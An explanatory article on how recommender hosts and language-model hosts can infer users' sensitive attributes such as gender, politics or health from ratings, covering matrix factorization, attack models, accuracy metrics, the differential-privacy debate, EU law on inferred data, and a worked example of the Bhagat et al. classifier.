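# How untrusted recommenders and model hosts infer sensitive attributes of their users

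## How a recommender works and who sees what

A recommender is a system that predicts which items a user will like, such as films, products, songs or news stories, from the past behaviour of many users. Netflix, Amazon and YouTube all run one. The host, the party that runs the system and handles users' data, collects ratings, purchases or viewing histories to make these predictions. Those records often carry information about things the users never mentioned, such as their politics, health, religion or sexuality. Sensitive attributes are facts that a person may wish to withhold, and attribute inference is the prediction of such a fact from other data about the person. Companies that host language models can also infer sensitive attributes, because their users type long passages about their own lives into a chat window.

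A streaming service can estimate how a user votes from her ratings of films and programmes, even if it never asks and she never says. For *Managing your Private and Public Data* (2014), Salamatian, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,218 Americans in the autumn of 2012, who stated their party and rated whichever of 50 television shows they watched. There were 744 Democrats and 474 Republicans, so guessing "Democrat" every time would be right 61% of the time. The researchers then considered only whether each person clearly liked each of the five most-watched shows (four or five stars) or not, which gives 32 possible patterns. Guessing the more common party among the people who share each pattern is right 71% of the time.

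Ten points over a blanket guess is a modest gain. Two of the five shows were the political satire shows *The Daily Show* and *The Colbert Report*, so a service that holds only film ratings would probably have less to go on. But five yes-or-no answers is very little data, and about a third of the 50 shows correlated strongly with party. *How to Profile Privacy-Conscious Users in Recommender Systems* (2018) also cites work on age, gender, sexual orientation and drug use. The evidence for the last two comes from Facebook "likes", not star ratings, as Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues explain in *Recommending with an Agenda* (2013).

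### Matrix factorization

A recommender can choose films based on descriptions of them. The internet radio service Pandora did this for music by having a trained analyst score each song on hundreds of characteristics. The more common approach, collaborative filtering, uses the pattern of who liked what. Koren, Bell and Volinsky explained its best-known method, matrix factorization, in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009), after their success in the Netflix Prize, a public contest to predict film ratings.

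The method gives each user a short list of numbers and each film a list of the same length, usually 20 to 100 entries. To predict a rating, the computer multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose each list has two entries, and the woman's are 2.0 and 0.5 while a film's are 2.0 and 1.0. The predicted rating is 2.0 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 4.5 stars. A second film, with entries 0.5 and 1.0, gets 2.0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 1.5 stars, so the service will not put it on her front page.

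Working systems also correct for rating tendencies that don't depend on the match between person and film. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average rating over all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and a user called Joe rates films 0.3 lower than most people. That gives 3.9 stars before Joe's particular tastes are considered, and the product of the two lists then raises or lowers the figure.

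The service learns these lists from the known ratings. It compares each rating with its prediction and adjusts the numbers to shrink the error. Suppose the woman gives the second film 4 stars, 2.5 more than predicted. Each of her numbers then changes by a step size (0.1, say) times the error times the film's matching number, and each of the film's numbers changes in the same way, using hers. Her list goes from (2.0, 0.5) to (2.125, 0.75), the film's goes from (0.5, 1.0) to (1.0, 1.125), and the new prediction is about 3 stars. Real systems take much smaller steps, make many passes, and add a penalty that keeps the numbers from growing too large. Her rating has now changed both her own list and the film's, which the service uses for everybody.

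These numbers can correlate with facts that nobody entered. When Koren and colleagues factorized the Netflix ratings, using no other data, the first number in each film's list ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience at one end to serious films with strong female leads at the other. A user's first number is therefore some evidence of gender, though it is weak for anyone near the middle. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* (2025) also reports experiments in which stereotyped genre preferences made it more likely that an attacker could infer a user's gender.

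Koren and colleagues also show how to use declared attributes, such as gender, age group or income, to improve predictions for users who have rated few items. This works only to the extent that the attribute and the ratings are correlated, and the same correlation makes it possible to use a person's ratings to improve a guess about an attribute such as gender.

### Four things that can give a user away

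1. The data she hands over. This means ratings, or with a language model the text of her conversations, but it also takes in purchases, searches and even mouse movements, which recommenders use when ratings are scarce. A host may hold more than its own site collects. According to *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026), Google also has data on people's visits to news websites that include its services, and those visits may influence what YouTube shows them.

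2. Gradients. A gradient is the correction to a model's numbers computed from one user's data, like the adjustment in the example above. In a federated recommender the ratings stay on users' devices and only such corrections travel to the server. Mi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems*, call what the server collects "privacy-free". Roy, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems*, hold that shared gradients can still expose which items a user has rated. The arithmetic favours Roy and colleagues, at least for the plain version of the method, because a film she has not rated produces no error and so no correction.

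3. The trained model. Its numbers are the sum of many people's corrections, and a host may sell the model, publish it or let customers query it. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Attacks*, a survey of the field, cite many studies in which models retained information about the data that went into them.

4. The recommendations. An audit of YouTube during the 2022 French presidential campaign, *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), found that users were significantly likelier to get videos matching the politics of those they had already watched. Anyone who can see her list of suggestions can therefore make a guess about her viewing. Even lists that are the same for every visitor can leak. In 2011 Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, in *You Might Also Like*, monitored public "related items" lists over time and inferred from the changes what particular people had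 added to their records.

### Attack models

Whether a recommender is private depends on the attacker. An attack model specifies the attacker's position in the system, whether it follows the agreed procedure, and what data it already has.

The mildest attacker inside the system is the curious host, which follows the procedure but analyses everything it sees. Papers usually call it "honest-but-curious" or "semi-honest". A malicious host departs from the procedure, or chooses its questions, to learn more. Bhagat and colleagues designed one as a demonstration. Their recommender gives real recommendations and, like many services, asks new users to rate a few films, but it picks the films whose ratings will best separate, say, men from women. Its recommendations were about as good as those from other ways of choosing the films, so a user would have trouble noticing. An outside observer sees only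 what the system releases or displays.

| Attacker | What it sees | Does it follow the procedure? | What it typically has already |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious host | Whatever users send (ratings, text or gradients), the model, the recommendations | Yes | Records of users who have stated the attribute |
| Malicious host | The same, plus answers to questions it chose for the purpose | No | The same |
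| Outside observer | Public lists, a released model, or the recommendations on someone's screen | Yes if it only watches, no if it sets up fake accounts | A few of the target's purchases or ratings |
| Host colluding with some users | All that the host sees, plus those users' own data and whatever the system sends them | Varies | Records of users who have stated the attribute |

Collusion matters most where a system protects people by showing the host only totals. Suppose ten users rate a film and the host learns only that their ratings add up to 38. If nine of them give the host their ratings, and those add up to 34, the tenth user gave 4 stars. Colluding users can also be fake. Calandrino and colleagues describe a simple attack in which an outsider creates fake users with profiles similar to the target's, then looks at what the system recommends to them.

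A host can also move from one row to another. Roy and colleagues call it "mission creep" when a server that starts out honest later changes its business strategy, or passes to another company that wants the data for something else. A user who rates films for ten years is therefore trusting every future owner of the service as well as the present one.

Besides attribute inference, three attacker goals recur in this literature. Re-identification means finding out whose record an anonymous record is. Membership inference means finding out whether a person's data was used to train a model. Reconstruction means recovering raw data, such as ratings, from something computed from it. Papers use these names inconsistently. Wu and colleagues found that some papers use "model inversion" for attribute inference and others use it for reconstruction, so it helps to check what each attack recovered before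 comparing success rates.

### Auxiliary data

To guess a user's politics from their ratings, the attacker needs auxiliary data that shows how the two are related, typically records of other people whose politics are known. A host can get this data easily because some users fill in optional profile fields or mention their party in a review. The host trains a classifier (a program that learns from examples to sort people into groups) on those users' ratings and applies it to everyone else.

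According to Salamatian and colleagues, under 1% of Facebook users disclosed their political views on their public profiles. On a service with 10 million users, even half of 1% is 50,000 people, about forty times as many as they surveyed. Those disclosures can expose the politics of users who keep their own views private, and those users have no say in it.

People who volunteer an attribute may differ from those who withhold it, which can make the attacker's guesses less accurate. In a first trial of the television survey on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, 80% of those who completed it were Democrats, and the researchers had to recruit the two parties separately to reduce the imbalance. Published attacks are mostly tested in ways that avoid this problem. Bhagat and colleagues, for example, split single datasets into simulated disclosers and withholders, although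 everyone in them had supplied the attribute. Such tests probably somewhat overstate how well the attacks work on real users who withhold the attribute on purpose.

An outside observer usually needs a different kind of auxiliary data, namely part of the target's own history. Calandrino and colleagues list several sources: reviews that the site marks as a "verified purchase", Kindle passages that readers share along with the identity of the book, favourite books on a Facebook profile, and everyday conversation with friends and coworkers.

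### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC

Suppose a service gives each of five viewers a score between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to be a Republican. The two actual Republicans score 0.9 and 0.4, and the three Democrats score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The service calls everyone above 0.5 a Republican.

Accuracy is the share of guesses that are correct. Here the guesses are correct for one Republican and two Democrats, so accuracy is three out of five, or 60%. Guessing "Democrat" for all five people would also score 60%.

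Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy within each group. The service correctly identifies half of the Republicans and two thirds of the Democrats, so its balanced accuracy is 58%. Guessing "Democrat" for everyone would be right for all of the Democrats and none of the Republicans, so its balanced accuracy would be 50% whatever the sizes of the groups.

AUC (area under the curve) depends only on how the scores rank people, not on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the attribute scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Here, the Republican scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a Republican and a Democrat, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The service's scores are therefore much better than its 60% accuracy suggests. The problem is the cut-off, since a cut-off of 0.35 would get four out of five people right.

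Accuracy figures mean little without the sizes of the groups. Salamatian and colleagues predicted party with 71% accuracy, ten points better than guessing the same party for everyone. Bhagat and colleagues used a version of MovieLens, a film-ratings dataset common in research, in which men outnumber women 2.5 to 1, so guessing "man" every time is also right 71% of the time. For this reason they report AUC. Using all of a person's television ratings, their classifiers reached an AUC of 0.74 to 0.78 on party. An AUC of 0.78 means that the classifier rates a random Republican as more likely to be Republican than a random Democrat 78% of the time, not that it classifies 78% of viewers correctly.

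Balanced accuracy needs even more careful interpretation when an attribute is rare. Suppose 20 people in 1,000 have an illness, and a classifier is right about 80% of the sick and 80% of the healthy. Its balanced accuracy is 80%. It flags 16 of the 20 sick people but also 196 of the 980 healthy ones, so fewer than 8% of the people it flags have the illness.

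## When a good guess counts as a privacy breach

Ana has never told her film service about her medical condition, but the service infers from her ratings that she probably has it. Nobody opened her medical file, and she gave the service the ratings herself. Whether the service has breached her privacy depends on what one compares its guess with, and researchers and judges have chosen different comparisons.

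### Four things an attacker may want

Attribute inference can be defined exactly as a game, an idea researchers took from cryptography. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) collects such games from the research literature. A referee draws a set of people at random and trains a model on their records. The referee then picks a target and gives the attacker part of the target's record, access to the model, and knowledge of the population the records came from. The attacker wins by correctly naming the missing part. In Ana's case, the attacker gets her ratings and must name her condition.

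A win means little by itself, so Salem and colleagues measure the attacker's advantage over a baseline, the success rate of someone with the same prior knowledge and no model:

advantage = (success rate − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

In the television survey, ratings of five shows predicted a viewer's party 71% of the time, compared with 61% for guessing the same party for everyone. The advantage is 0.10 / 0.39, or about 0.26, so the ratings closed about a quarter of the gap between that guess and certainty.

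As an example of re-identification, suppose the service publishes its ratings with numbers in place of names. A colleague who remembers Ana talking about three obscure films finds that only one record contains all three, and can now read everything else she has rated.

Membership inference alone can reveal a sensitive attribute. Suppose the service trains a separate recommender on the ratings of subscribers who joined a film club for people recovering from an eating disorder. Anyone who can establish that Ana's ratings are in the training data learns that she is recovering from an eating disorder.

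In *Exposing Private User Behaviors of Collaborative Filtering via Model Inversion Techniques*, Hidano, Murakami and colleagues (2020) showed how to reconstruct users' past film ratings. Their attacker creates fake accounts whose ratings link a sensitive film to harmless "decoy" films that the service rarely recommends. When a decoy is recommended to someone, the attacker concludes that this person has probably rated the sensitive film.

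Hidano and colleagues distinguish behaviour, such as purchases and ratings, from attributes, such as gender or politics, which a person has independently of the system. In practice, the two can overlap. When they ran the same attack on location data, they treated hospital visits as the private behaviour, but a recovered hospital visit is also evidence about someone's health. Protection against one kind of attack also doesn't always extend to others. Salem and colleagues show that a model can resist membership inference and still be open to reconstruction, because the standard reconstruction game gives the attacker more initial knowledge.

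Re-identification and reconstruction can only succeed if a person's data went into the system, and membership inference tests whether it did. Attribute inference also works on people whose data never went in. Most of the disagreement about whether attribute inference breaches privacy comes from this difference.

### Smoking and cancer

Dwork, Smith and colleagues, in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, give the example of an attacker who correctly guesses the sickle cell status of 99.999% of the people in a database. Any sensible notion of privacy counts that as a breach. Ana's case is harder to judge because the guess is much weaker and her own record may have contributed almost nothing to it.

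In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a release of statistics is private if nobody can use it to determine a sensitive fact about a person more accurately than they could without it. A study showing that smoking causes cancer fails this test, because anyone who knows that a certain man smokes can learn from the study that his risk of cancer is high. The keynote lecture *Differential Privacy and Data Analysis* gives the example of an insurance company that knows Alice smokes, reads the study and raises her rates. Alice is worse off, but she would be just as badly off if she had never been in the study.

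The lecture instead calls an analysis private if the analyst learns almost nothing about Alice that the same analysis would not have shown with her record removed. Differential privacy is a mathematical form of this guarantee, which researchers obtain by adding noise. Like the lecture, *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), a paper on the 2020 US census, rejects comparing beliefs before and after a release because that would count learning general knowledge, such as the link between smoking and cancer, as a violation.

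The argument became a public dispute in 2021, when Kenny and colleagues tested a demonstration version of the differential privacy system that the US Census Bureau planned to use for the 2020 census. They predicted the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from surnames and addresses. The predictions were as accurate with the new, noisier data as with the 2010 data, and they concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

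Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied that the system was working as intended, since the census exists to reveal such patterns. The predictor captures a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, so a woman who moves across the country gets a different prediction even though her ethnicity has not changed. To call this a breach, they wrote, "is to define science to be a privacy attack". But they objected to the 2010 method, which by the Bureau's own analysis came close to publishing nearly three quarters of the responses. That would let someone learn a particular household's actual answers rather than predict them.

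On its own ground I find this argument hard to answer.

  

A statistical agency cannot publish useful statistics and also promise that nobody will ever learn anything new about anybody. For example, if a study links smoking to cancer, anyone who knows that Alice smokes can infer that she has a higher risk of cancer. Staying out of the study would not protect her from this inference, because researchers would find the link without her.

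### Ana in numbers

Suppose 10% of people have the condition. Given Ana's ratings, a model trained without her data estimates a 40% chance that she has it, and a model trained with her data estimates 41%.

A small example shows where such figures could come from. Suppose there are 400 other subscribers, 40 of whom have the condition, and Ana's pattern of ratings appears in 24 of those 40 and in 36 of the 360 without it. Then 24 of the 60 people who share her pattern have the condition, or 40%. Adding Ana, who also has it, raises the share to 25 of 61, or 41%.

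One point therefore comes from training on her. The other thirty come from applying a general pattern to ratings that she gave for another purpose, which was to get film suggestions. How serious the guess looks depends on the baseline:

| Baseline for the 41% | Its value | Gap | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common the condition is | 10% | 31 points | Everything that her ratings and the model add |
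| The same model trained without Ana | 40% | 1 point | The effect of her being in the training data |
| The attacker's own estimate from other data, without the model | 25%, say | 16 points | What access to the model adds for this attacker |

Differential privacy limits the one-point gap, which matters despite its small size. An attacker who sees the count change from 24 out of 60 to 25 out of 61 when Ana joins knows for certain that she has the condition. The gap can also be much larger for unusual people. If nobody else shared Ana's pattern, a model trained without her would have no basis for a guess, while a model trained with her might have memorised her answer. Salem and colleagues therefore warn that an average over all users can hide a high risk for outliers.

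### Attribute inference and filling in blanks

The third baseline in the table is the one that researchers can measure. Statisticians have long filled in missing survey answers using the answers of similar people, a practice called imputation, and have not traditionally treated it as a privacy problem. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, asked whether attacks on trained models do any better than imputation.

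One study used about 925,000 Texas hospital records and 1.68 million US census records, and trained a small neural network on 50,000 records from each. The hospital model predicted which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had undergone, and the census model predicted whether a person earned more than $90,000. The attacker knew the rest of a person's record and had to guess gender, race or ethnicity. In three of the four tests, three of the four attacks on the model did no better than always guessing the most common answer. The fourth attack combined the model's output with imputation, which predicts the missing attribute from the known ones, and beat imputation alone by only one to five points.

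Average accuracy hides the risk to people with a less common attribute, so Jayaraman and Evans also had the attacker pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from a group of 10,000. About 28% of the group was Hispanic, so random picks would get about 28 right. The table shows how many picks were right, depending on how many similar records the attacker already had.

| Attacker's own records | Imputation alone | Imputation plus queries to the model | Imputation plus the model's internal numbers |
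|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62 | 60 | 64 |
| 500 | 39 | 42 | 51 |
| 50 | 24 | 33 | 50 |

An attacker with 5,000 records of its own gained nothing measurable from the model, but one with only 50 records doubled its hit rate if it could read the model's internal numbers. In the census data, an attacker with 500 records, looking for the 6% of people who were Asian, made 85 correct guesses with the model, up from 25 without it.

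The attacker learned the general pattern. The attacks worked about as well on people outside the training data as on people in it. When Jayaraman and Evans removed the 39 or so most exposed patients from the training data and retrained the hospital model, about 23 of them were still exposed. Training with differential privacy cut the model's accuracy on new patients from 46% to 30%, but the attacks remained about as successful as before. Bun and colleagues would predict this result, since differential privacy hides individual records but not general patterns.

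Jayaraman and Evans still don't consider this harmless. If the population data is public, releasing the model adds no risk. If it isn't, the model can let a stranger make guesses that weren't possible before, and a person harmed by such a guess doesn't care whether it came from her record or from other people's. They cite the computer scientist Graham Cormode, who argued in 2011 that such guesses are a privacy risk whether or not the person is in the training data.

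A film service's data probably counts as non-public, because few outsiders have thousands of records linking film ratings to health. If enough subscribers have disclosed a condition, the host is already in the position of the attacker with 5,000 records and does not need a leaky model.

### The host already has the ratings

Bun and colleagues begin with someone telling us that Mr. S smokes, and they don't address how that person knew. This is a fair simplification for a released model. A stranger who downloads the model and knows nothing about Ana stays at 10%, and needs her ratings to reach 40%. If the stranger stole her ratings, the theft is the breach, and the model made it worse.

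Ana gave the host her ratings to get film suggestions, and the thirty points come from the host's decision to run a health prediction on them. Promises about the training data don't affect that decision. If the host deletes Ana from the training data but keeps her ratings for making predictions, her figure falls from 41% to 40%. If it deletes the ratings altogether, the figure goes back to 10%. A host can therefore truthfully state in its privacy policy that it trains with differential privacy, yet give her almost no protection from its own predictions.

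A friend who guessed Ana's condition from her taste in films would have done nothing wrong. A company that runs a recommender can make the same guess about ten million subscribers, and may also sell advertising. The statistical argument shows that publishing a pattern is not in itself a breach, but it doesn't settle what someone who holds a person's data may do with that pattern. European law settles part of that question.

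### Inferred data in European law

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans processing data "revealing" political opinions, religion and certain other traits, as well as data about health, sex life and sexual orientation. It allows exceptions, such as explicit consent. The EU Court of Justice has read the article broadly.

Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required certain officials and heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests. An ethics commission published the declarations online, including the name of a spouse or partner. A partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation, and the Court held that Article 9 covers data that reveals such a trait indirectly. Case C-21/23, decided in 2024, concerned a German pharmacist who sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon.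 The Court held that the customers' order details were health data, even though it was only probable that the customers would take the medicines themselves.

The judges asked whether the data, combined with a little reasoning, reveals a protected fact about a person. Differential privacy instead considers what anyone could have concluded without that person's record. Under the judges' test, a host that labels Ana "probably has the condition" is handling health data. Similarly, current rules protect a political opinion inferred from browsing history, according to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*.

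It is less clear whether the ratings are sensitive data before anyone draws a conclusion from them. A partner's name or a medicine order points quite strongly to a fact about a person, while a pattern of film ratings points weakly to many. If weak statistical evidence were enough, nearly all behavioural data would be sensitive, and an ordinary film recommender would need explicit consent or another exception. This is the legal version of the worry about calling science a privacy attack. Neither judgment sets a threshold for how strong the evidence must be.

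In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that European law gave people much less control over conclusions drawn about them than over data they had supplied, and that the law should regulate the inferences themselves. Under their proposal, a host would have to explain before making a high-risk inference why the data is an acceptable basis for the conclusion, why the conclusion is relevant to the purpose, and whether the method is statistically reliable. People could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards. A health prediction by a film service would probably fail the relevance requirement, even if it was accurate.

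For a few days in November 2025, it looked as if the EU might stop treating inferred traits as sensitive data. A leaked draft of the European Commission's "Digital Omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law, limited Article 9 to data that "directly reveals" a trait. PPC Land, in *European Commission proposes major GDPR changes for AI and data processing*, reported that the draft expressly excluded information derived by comparison, cross-referencing or deduction, contrary to both judgments. The draft would still have protected a user's statement "I support the EPP" (the centre-right European People's Party), but not the same preference inferred from her visits to political websites. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objected in *Why Digital Omnibus puts GDPR ePrivacy at risk* (2025) that modern discrimination works through inference.

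The Commission dropped the change to the scope of sensitive data from its final proposal to amend the GDPR. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reported that Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, was "quite relieved".

The final proposal contains a new exception for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI. According to a note by the Council of the EU, it applies only where a company does not aim to process sensitive data but some remains in the system anyway, and only with safeguards. A recommender whose embeddings incidentally contain information about users' health might qualify. A classifier built to find people with Ana's condition should not, because it is meant to infer sensitive data. EDRi (2026) argues that the exception would still weaken the protection of inferred data, especially in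 large and opaque systems. That concern is reasonable, since outsiders would find it hard to check a company's aims.

The proposal is not yet law. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds safeguards on the use of sensitive data to train AI. Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament settles its position. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy rules, according to *Ranking* by the campaign group noyb. Until a new law passes, the Court's broad reading of Article 9 stands.

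### When the guess is wrong

Of the 60 people in the example who share Ana's pattern of ratings, Ben and 35 others are healthy. In the game that defines attribute inference, an attacker who names the wrong condition loses, so a wrong guess about Ben counts as a success for privacy. It won't feel like one to Ben if the host puts all 60 people into an advertising audience for the condition and the ads appear on his family's television, or if an insurer buys the list.

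Errors on this scale are normal. In the hospital experiment, the attacker with 5,000 records was wrong about 38 of the 100 patients it was most confident about.

Wrong guesses matter more in European law than in the game. In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the Court of Justice held that the ban in Article 9 of the GDPR applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. The GDPR also gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected, but this right is hard to apply to predictions. "40% likely" is accurate as a description of people with Ben's ratings, and the mistake is treating him as if he were ill. To correct it, he might have to show the host his medical records and so reveal more than he wanted it to know.

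Requiring more accurate inferences would help Ben but harm Ana. If the host added purchase histories and became right nine times out of ten, Ben would probably be off the list, and Ana would almost certainly be on it. A rule that required only reliable inferences would encourage the host to collect more data about both of them, so Wachter and Mittelstadt also ask whether the host should draw the inference at all.

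## What ratings tell the recommender

Public datasets of film ratings rarely include users' politics or health, but several include gender, so gender became the usual test of what ratings reveal. Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis (2012) showed in *BlurMe* that a recommender can infer a user's gender from ratings alone if a fairly small number of other users disclose theirs. They also proposed adding false ratings to hide a user's gender. Bhagat, Weinsberg, Ioannidis and colleagues later put the accuracy of this inference at close to 80%.

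They do not name the dataset behind the 80% figure, and the baseline differs between datasets. In MovieLens, always guessing "man" is right 71% of the time, so 80% accuracy would eliminate a little under a third of that guess's errors. In Flixster, another collection of film ratings, women outnumber men 1.7 to 1, so always guessing "woman" is right 63% of the time, and 80% accuracy would eliminate nearly half of the errors. In both cases the ratings add information, but the classifier is still wrong about one user in five.

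Most people could guess which film tastes help reveal a user's gender. *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems* surveyed 630 people, nearly half of them students, about how much they liked each of 21 genres. Other preferences being equal, people who liked action films very much had 5.4 times the odds of being men, compared with people who did not like them at all. For family films, the same comparison gave 6.7 times the odds of being women. The sample was small, so these figures are rough (the plausible range for action runs from 2 to 14). The researchers then counted how many of each user's films fell into typically male and typically female genres, and gave a classifier the two totals along with the ratings.

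Language models learn the same associations from their training text, so a host may be able to infer gender without data from users who have disclosed theirs. *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025) gives examples in which a language model was shown a list of films and answered that the viewer was probably female, citing the romances, fairy tales and Disney classics. The examples show that these guesses rest on stereotypes, but not how often they are right.

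### Taste, group and noise

Suppose someone gives a romance four stars. Perhaps this viewer likes that kind of film. Perhaps women in general rate this romance highly and the viewer is a woman. Or perhaps the viewer was in a good mood. The classifier that Bhagat and colleagues designed splits every rating into these three parts:

rating = u·v + z + noise

As in ordinary matrix factorization, u and v are short lists of numbers for the user and the film, and their product u·v is the part of the rating due to taste. The group part, z, is the typical rating that people of the user's gender give the film, so each film has two values, z₊ for women and z₋ for men. The noise averages zero.

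The host learns v and both values of z from users who have disclosed their gender, by running matrix factorization once with the group values added. A service that already recommends films with matrix factorization therefore has nearly everything it needs.

Then a new user rates some films and does not state a gender. The host doesn't know this user's u, so the classifier considers every possible u, treating moderate tastes as likelier than extreme ones, and works out which gender makes the ratings more probable overall. Bhagat and colleagues proved that this long calculation reduces to the sign of one number:

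score = δᵀM r̄

A positive score means "woman" and a negative score means "man". The symbols are easiest to follow with actual ratings.

### An example with two films

A service asks about a romance and a war film. To keep the arithmetic short, each film's list has a single entry, which measures how lavish the film is. Both films are lavish, so both entries are 1. Women typically give the romance 3.6 stars and men give it 2.4. Women typically give the war film 2.6 stars and men give it 3.4. The midpoint between the two groups is 3 stars for each film.

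Alex gives the romance 4 stars and the war film 2. Sam gives both films 4.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| r̄ | The user's ratings, each minus the midpoint between the two groups | (1, −1) for Alex, (1, 1) for Sam |
| δ | Half the gap between the groups for each film, (z₊ − z₋)/2 | (0.6, −0.4) |
| V | The lists v of the rated films, stacked one per row | 1 above 1 |
| λ | The variance (spread) of the noise divided by the variance of tastes | 2 |
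| I | The identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged | ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere |
| M | I − V(λI + VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which takes out the part of r̄ that taste can explain | 0.75 on the diagonal, −0.25 elsewhere |

The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the whole product comes out as a single number.

Multiplying by M amounts to estimating the user's taste and subtracting it. The estimate is the sum of the entries of r̄, divided by λ plus the number of films, because both films have the value 1. For Alex this is (1 − 1)/4 = 0. Alex shows no special liking for lavish films, so (1, −1) is unchanged. The score is 0.6 × 1 + (−0.4) × (−1) = 1.00.

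The estimate for Sam is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Sam seems either to like lavish productions or to give high ratings in general, and the classifier can't distinguish the two. It subtracts half a star from each rating, which leaves (0.5, 0.5), and the score is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10.

The score also gives a confidence:

probability of "woman" = 1 / (1 + e^(−2 × score / σ²))

where σ² is the variance of the noise. With a variance of 1, Alex is a woman with a probability of 88%, and Sam with a probability of 55%. Both gave the romance the same four stars. Sam's rating counts for much less because Sam also liked the war film, which points the other way, and because generosity explains part of both ratings. If the classifier skipped M and used the raw (1, 1), Sam's score would be 0.20 and the probability 60%.

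λ controls how much the classifier puts down to taste. With a λ close to zero, tastes vary enormously compared with the noise, taste explains both of Sam's ratings completely, and the probability drops to 50%. For the real datasets, Bhagat and colleagues found that a λ of 100 or 200 worked best for films and 10 for television. At such high values the classifier probably makes little allowance for taste until a user has rated many films.

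These probabilities assume that women and men are equally common among the users. Bhagat and colleagues add a term for groups of different sizes. If men outnumber women 2.5 to 1, as in MovieLens, the probability that Alex is a woman falls from 88% to 75%. For Sam it falls from 55% to 33%, so the best guess changes to "man".

### A recommender that picks its questions

So far the host has used whatever ratings it received. Bhagat and colleagues designed a malicious host that chooses which films to ask new users about, and they developed two methods for choosing them.

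The simpler of their two methods, MaxGap, needs no calculation while the user is answering. The host sorts the films by the absolute value of δ and first asks about the film with the largest gap between the groups, which in the example is the romance. After Alex and Sam both rate it 4, the probability of "woman" is 69% for each. Their answers about the war film then change it to 88% for Alex and 55% for Sam.

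MaxGap can choose films so similar that the second rating adds little. Suppose the service also has a costume drama that is as lavish as the romance and has a δ of 0.5. MaxGap would choose it right after the romance, because the war film's δ is only 0.4. But anyone who likes lavish productions will rate both the romance and the costume drama highly, so the second rating adds little information. Averaged over all users in this model, the classifier is wrong about 31% of the time after the romance alone, 29% after the romance and the costume drama, and 24% after the romance and the war film.

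The active method avoids this waste. For each film the user has not yet rated, the host calculates the probability of guessing the user's gender wrongly after each possible rating. It then averages these probabilities, weighting each by how likely that rating is given the answers so far. The host asks about the film with the lowest average and repeats the calculation with the new answer, until its confidence passes a threshold it has chosen.

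Bhagat and colleagues tried both methods on MovieLens, Flixster and the television survey that asked Americans for their party. From the survey, they kept the 992 people who had rated at least ten of the 50 shows. The table gives the AUC when a classifier could use all of a person's ratings. The strongest competitor was logistic regression, a standard classifier that gives every film a weight and adds up the weights.

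| Dataset | Attribute | Larger group | AUC, taste-and-group classifier | AUC, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, about 6,000 users | Gender | 2.5 men per woman | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| MovieLens | Age, 18–35 or 36–65 | 1.3 older users per younger one | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Television survey, 992 users | Gender | 1.8 women per man | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Television survey | Party | 1.6 Democrats per Republican | 0.75 | 0.78 |
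| Flixster, about 26,000 users | Gender | 1.7 women per man | 0.65 | 0.86 |

Logistic regression performs best in every row, and by a wide margin on Flixster. This may be partly because it received a zero for every film a person had not rated, so it could use which films they rated as well as how many stars they gave. The classifier in the example uses only the stars. If this explanation is right, people who watch films without rating them still reveal a good deal about themselves.

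When the user has answered only a few questions, the ranking reverses. After ten questions, the active method was 3% to 20% more accurate than its competitors, depending on the dataset, and after about twenty films it came reasonably close to classifiers that had a person's complete history. The comparison somewhat favours the active method, because the other classifiers had to choose their questions with a cruder technique, which replaces all the ratings a user might give with a single prediction. Bhagat and colleagues acknowledge that this technique can lead to poor questions.

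MaxGap did nearly as well as the active method on gender in MovieLens and on party in the television survey. It did worst on gender in the television survey, where men and women differed least in how they rated individual shows. A list sorted once in advance is therefore sometimes enough for a host.

To test whether users would notice, Bhagat and colleagues set aside ten ratings per person and, after every ten questions, used the answers to predict them. The errors were about the same as when the service asked about films in random order, or about the films that divide opinion most, a method other researchers had designed to learn tastes quickly. MaxGap was visibly worse in one case, gender in the television survey. The questions also look innocent, because an honest service could ask any of them to learn what someone likes.

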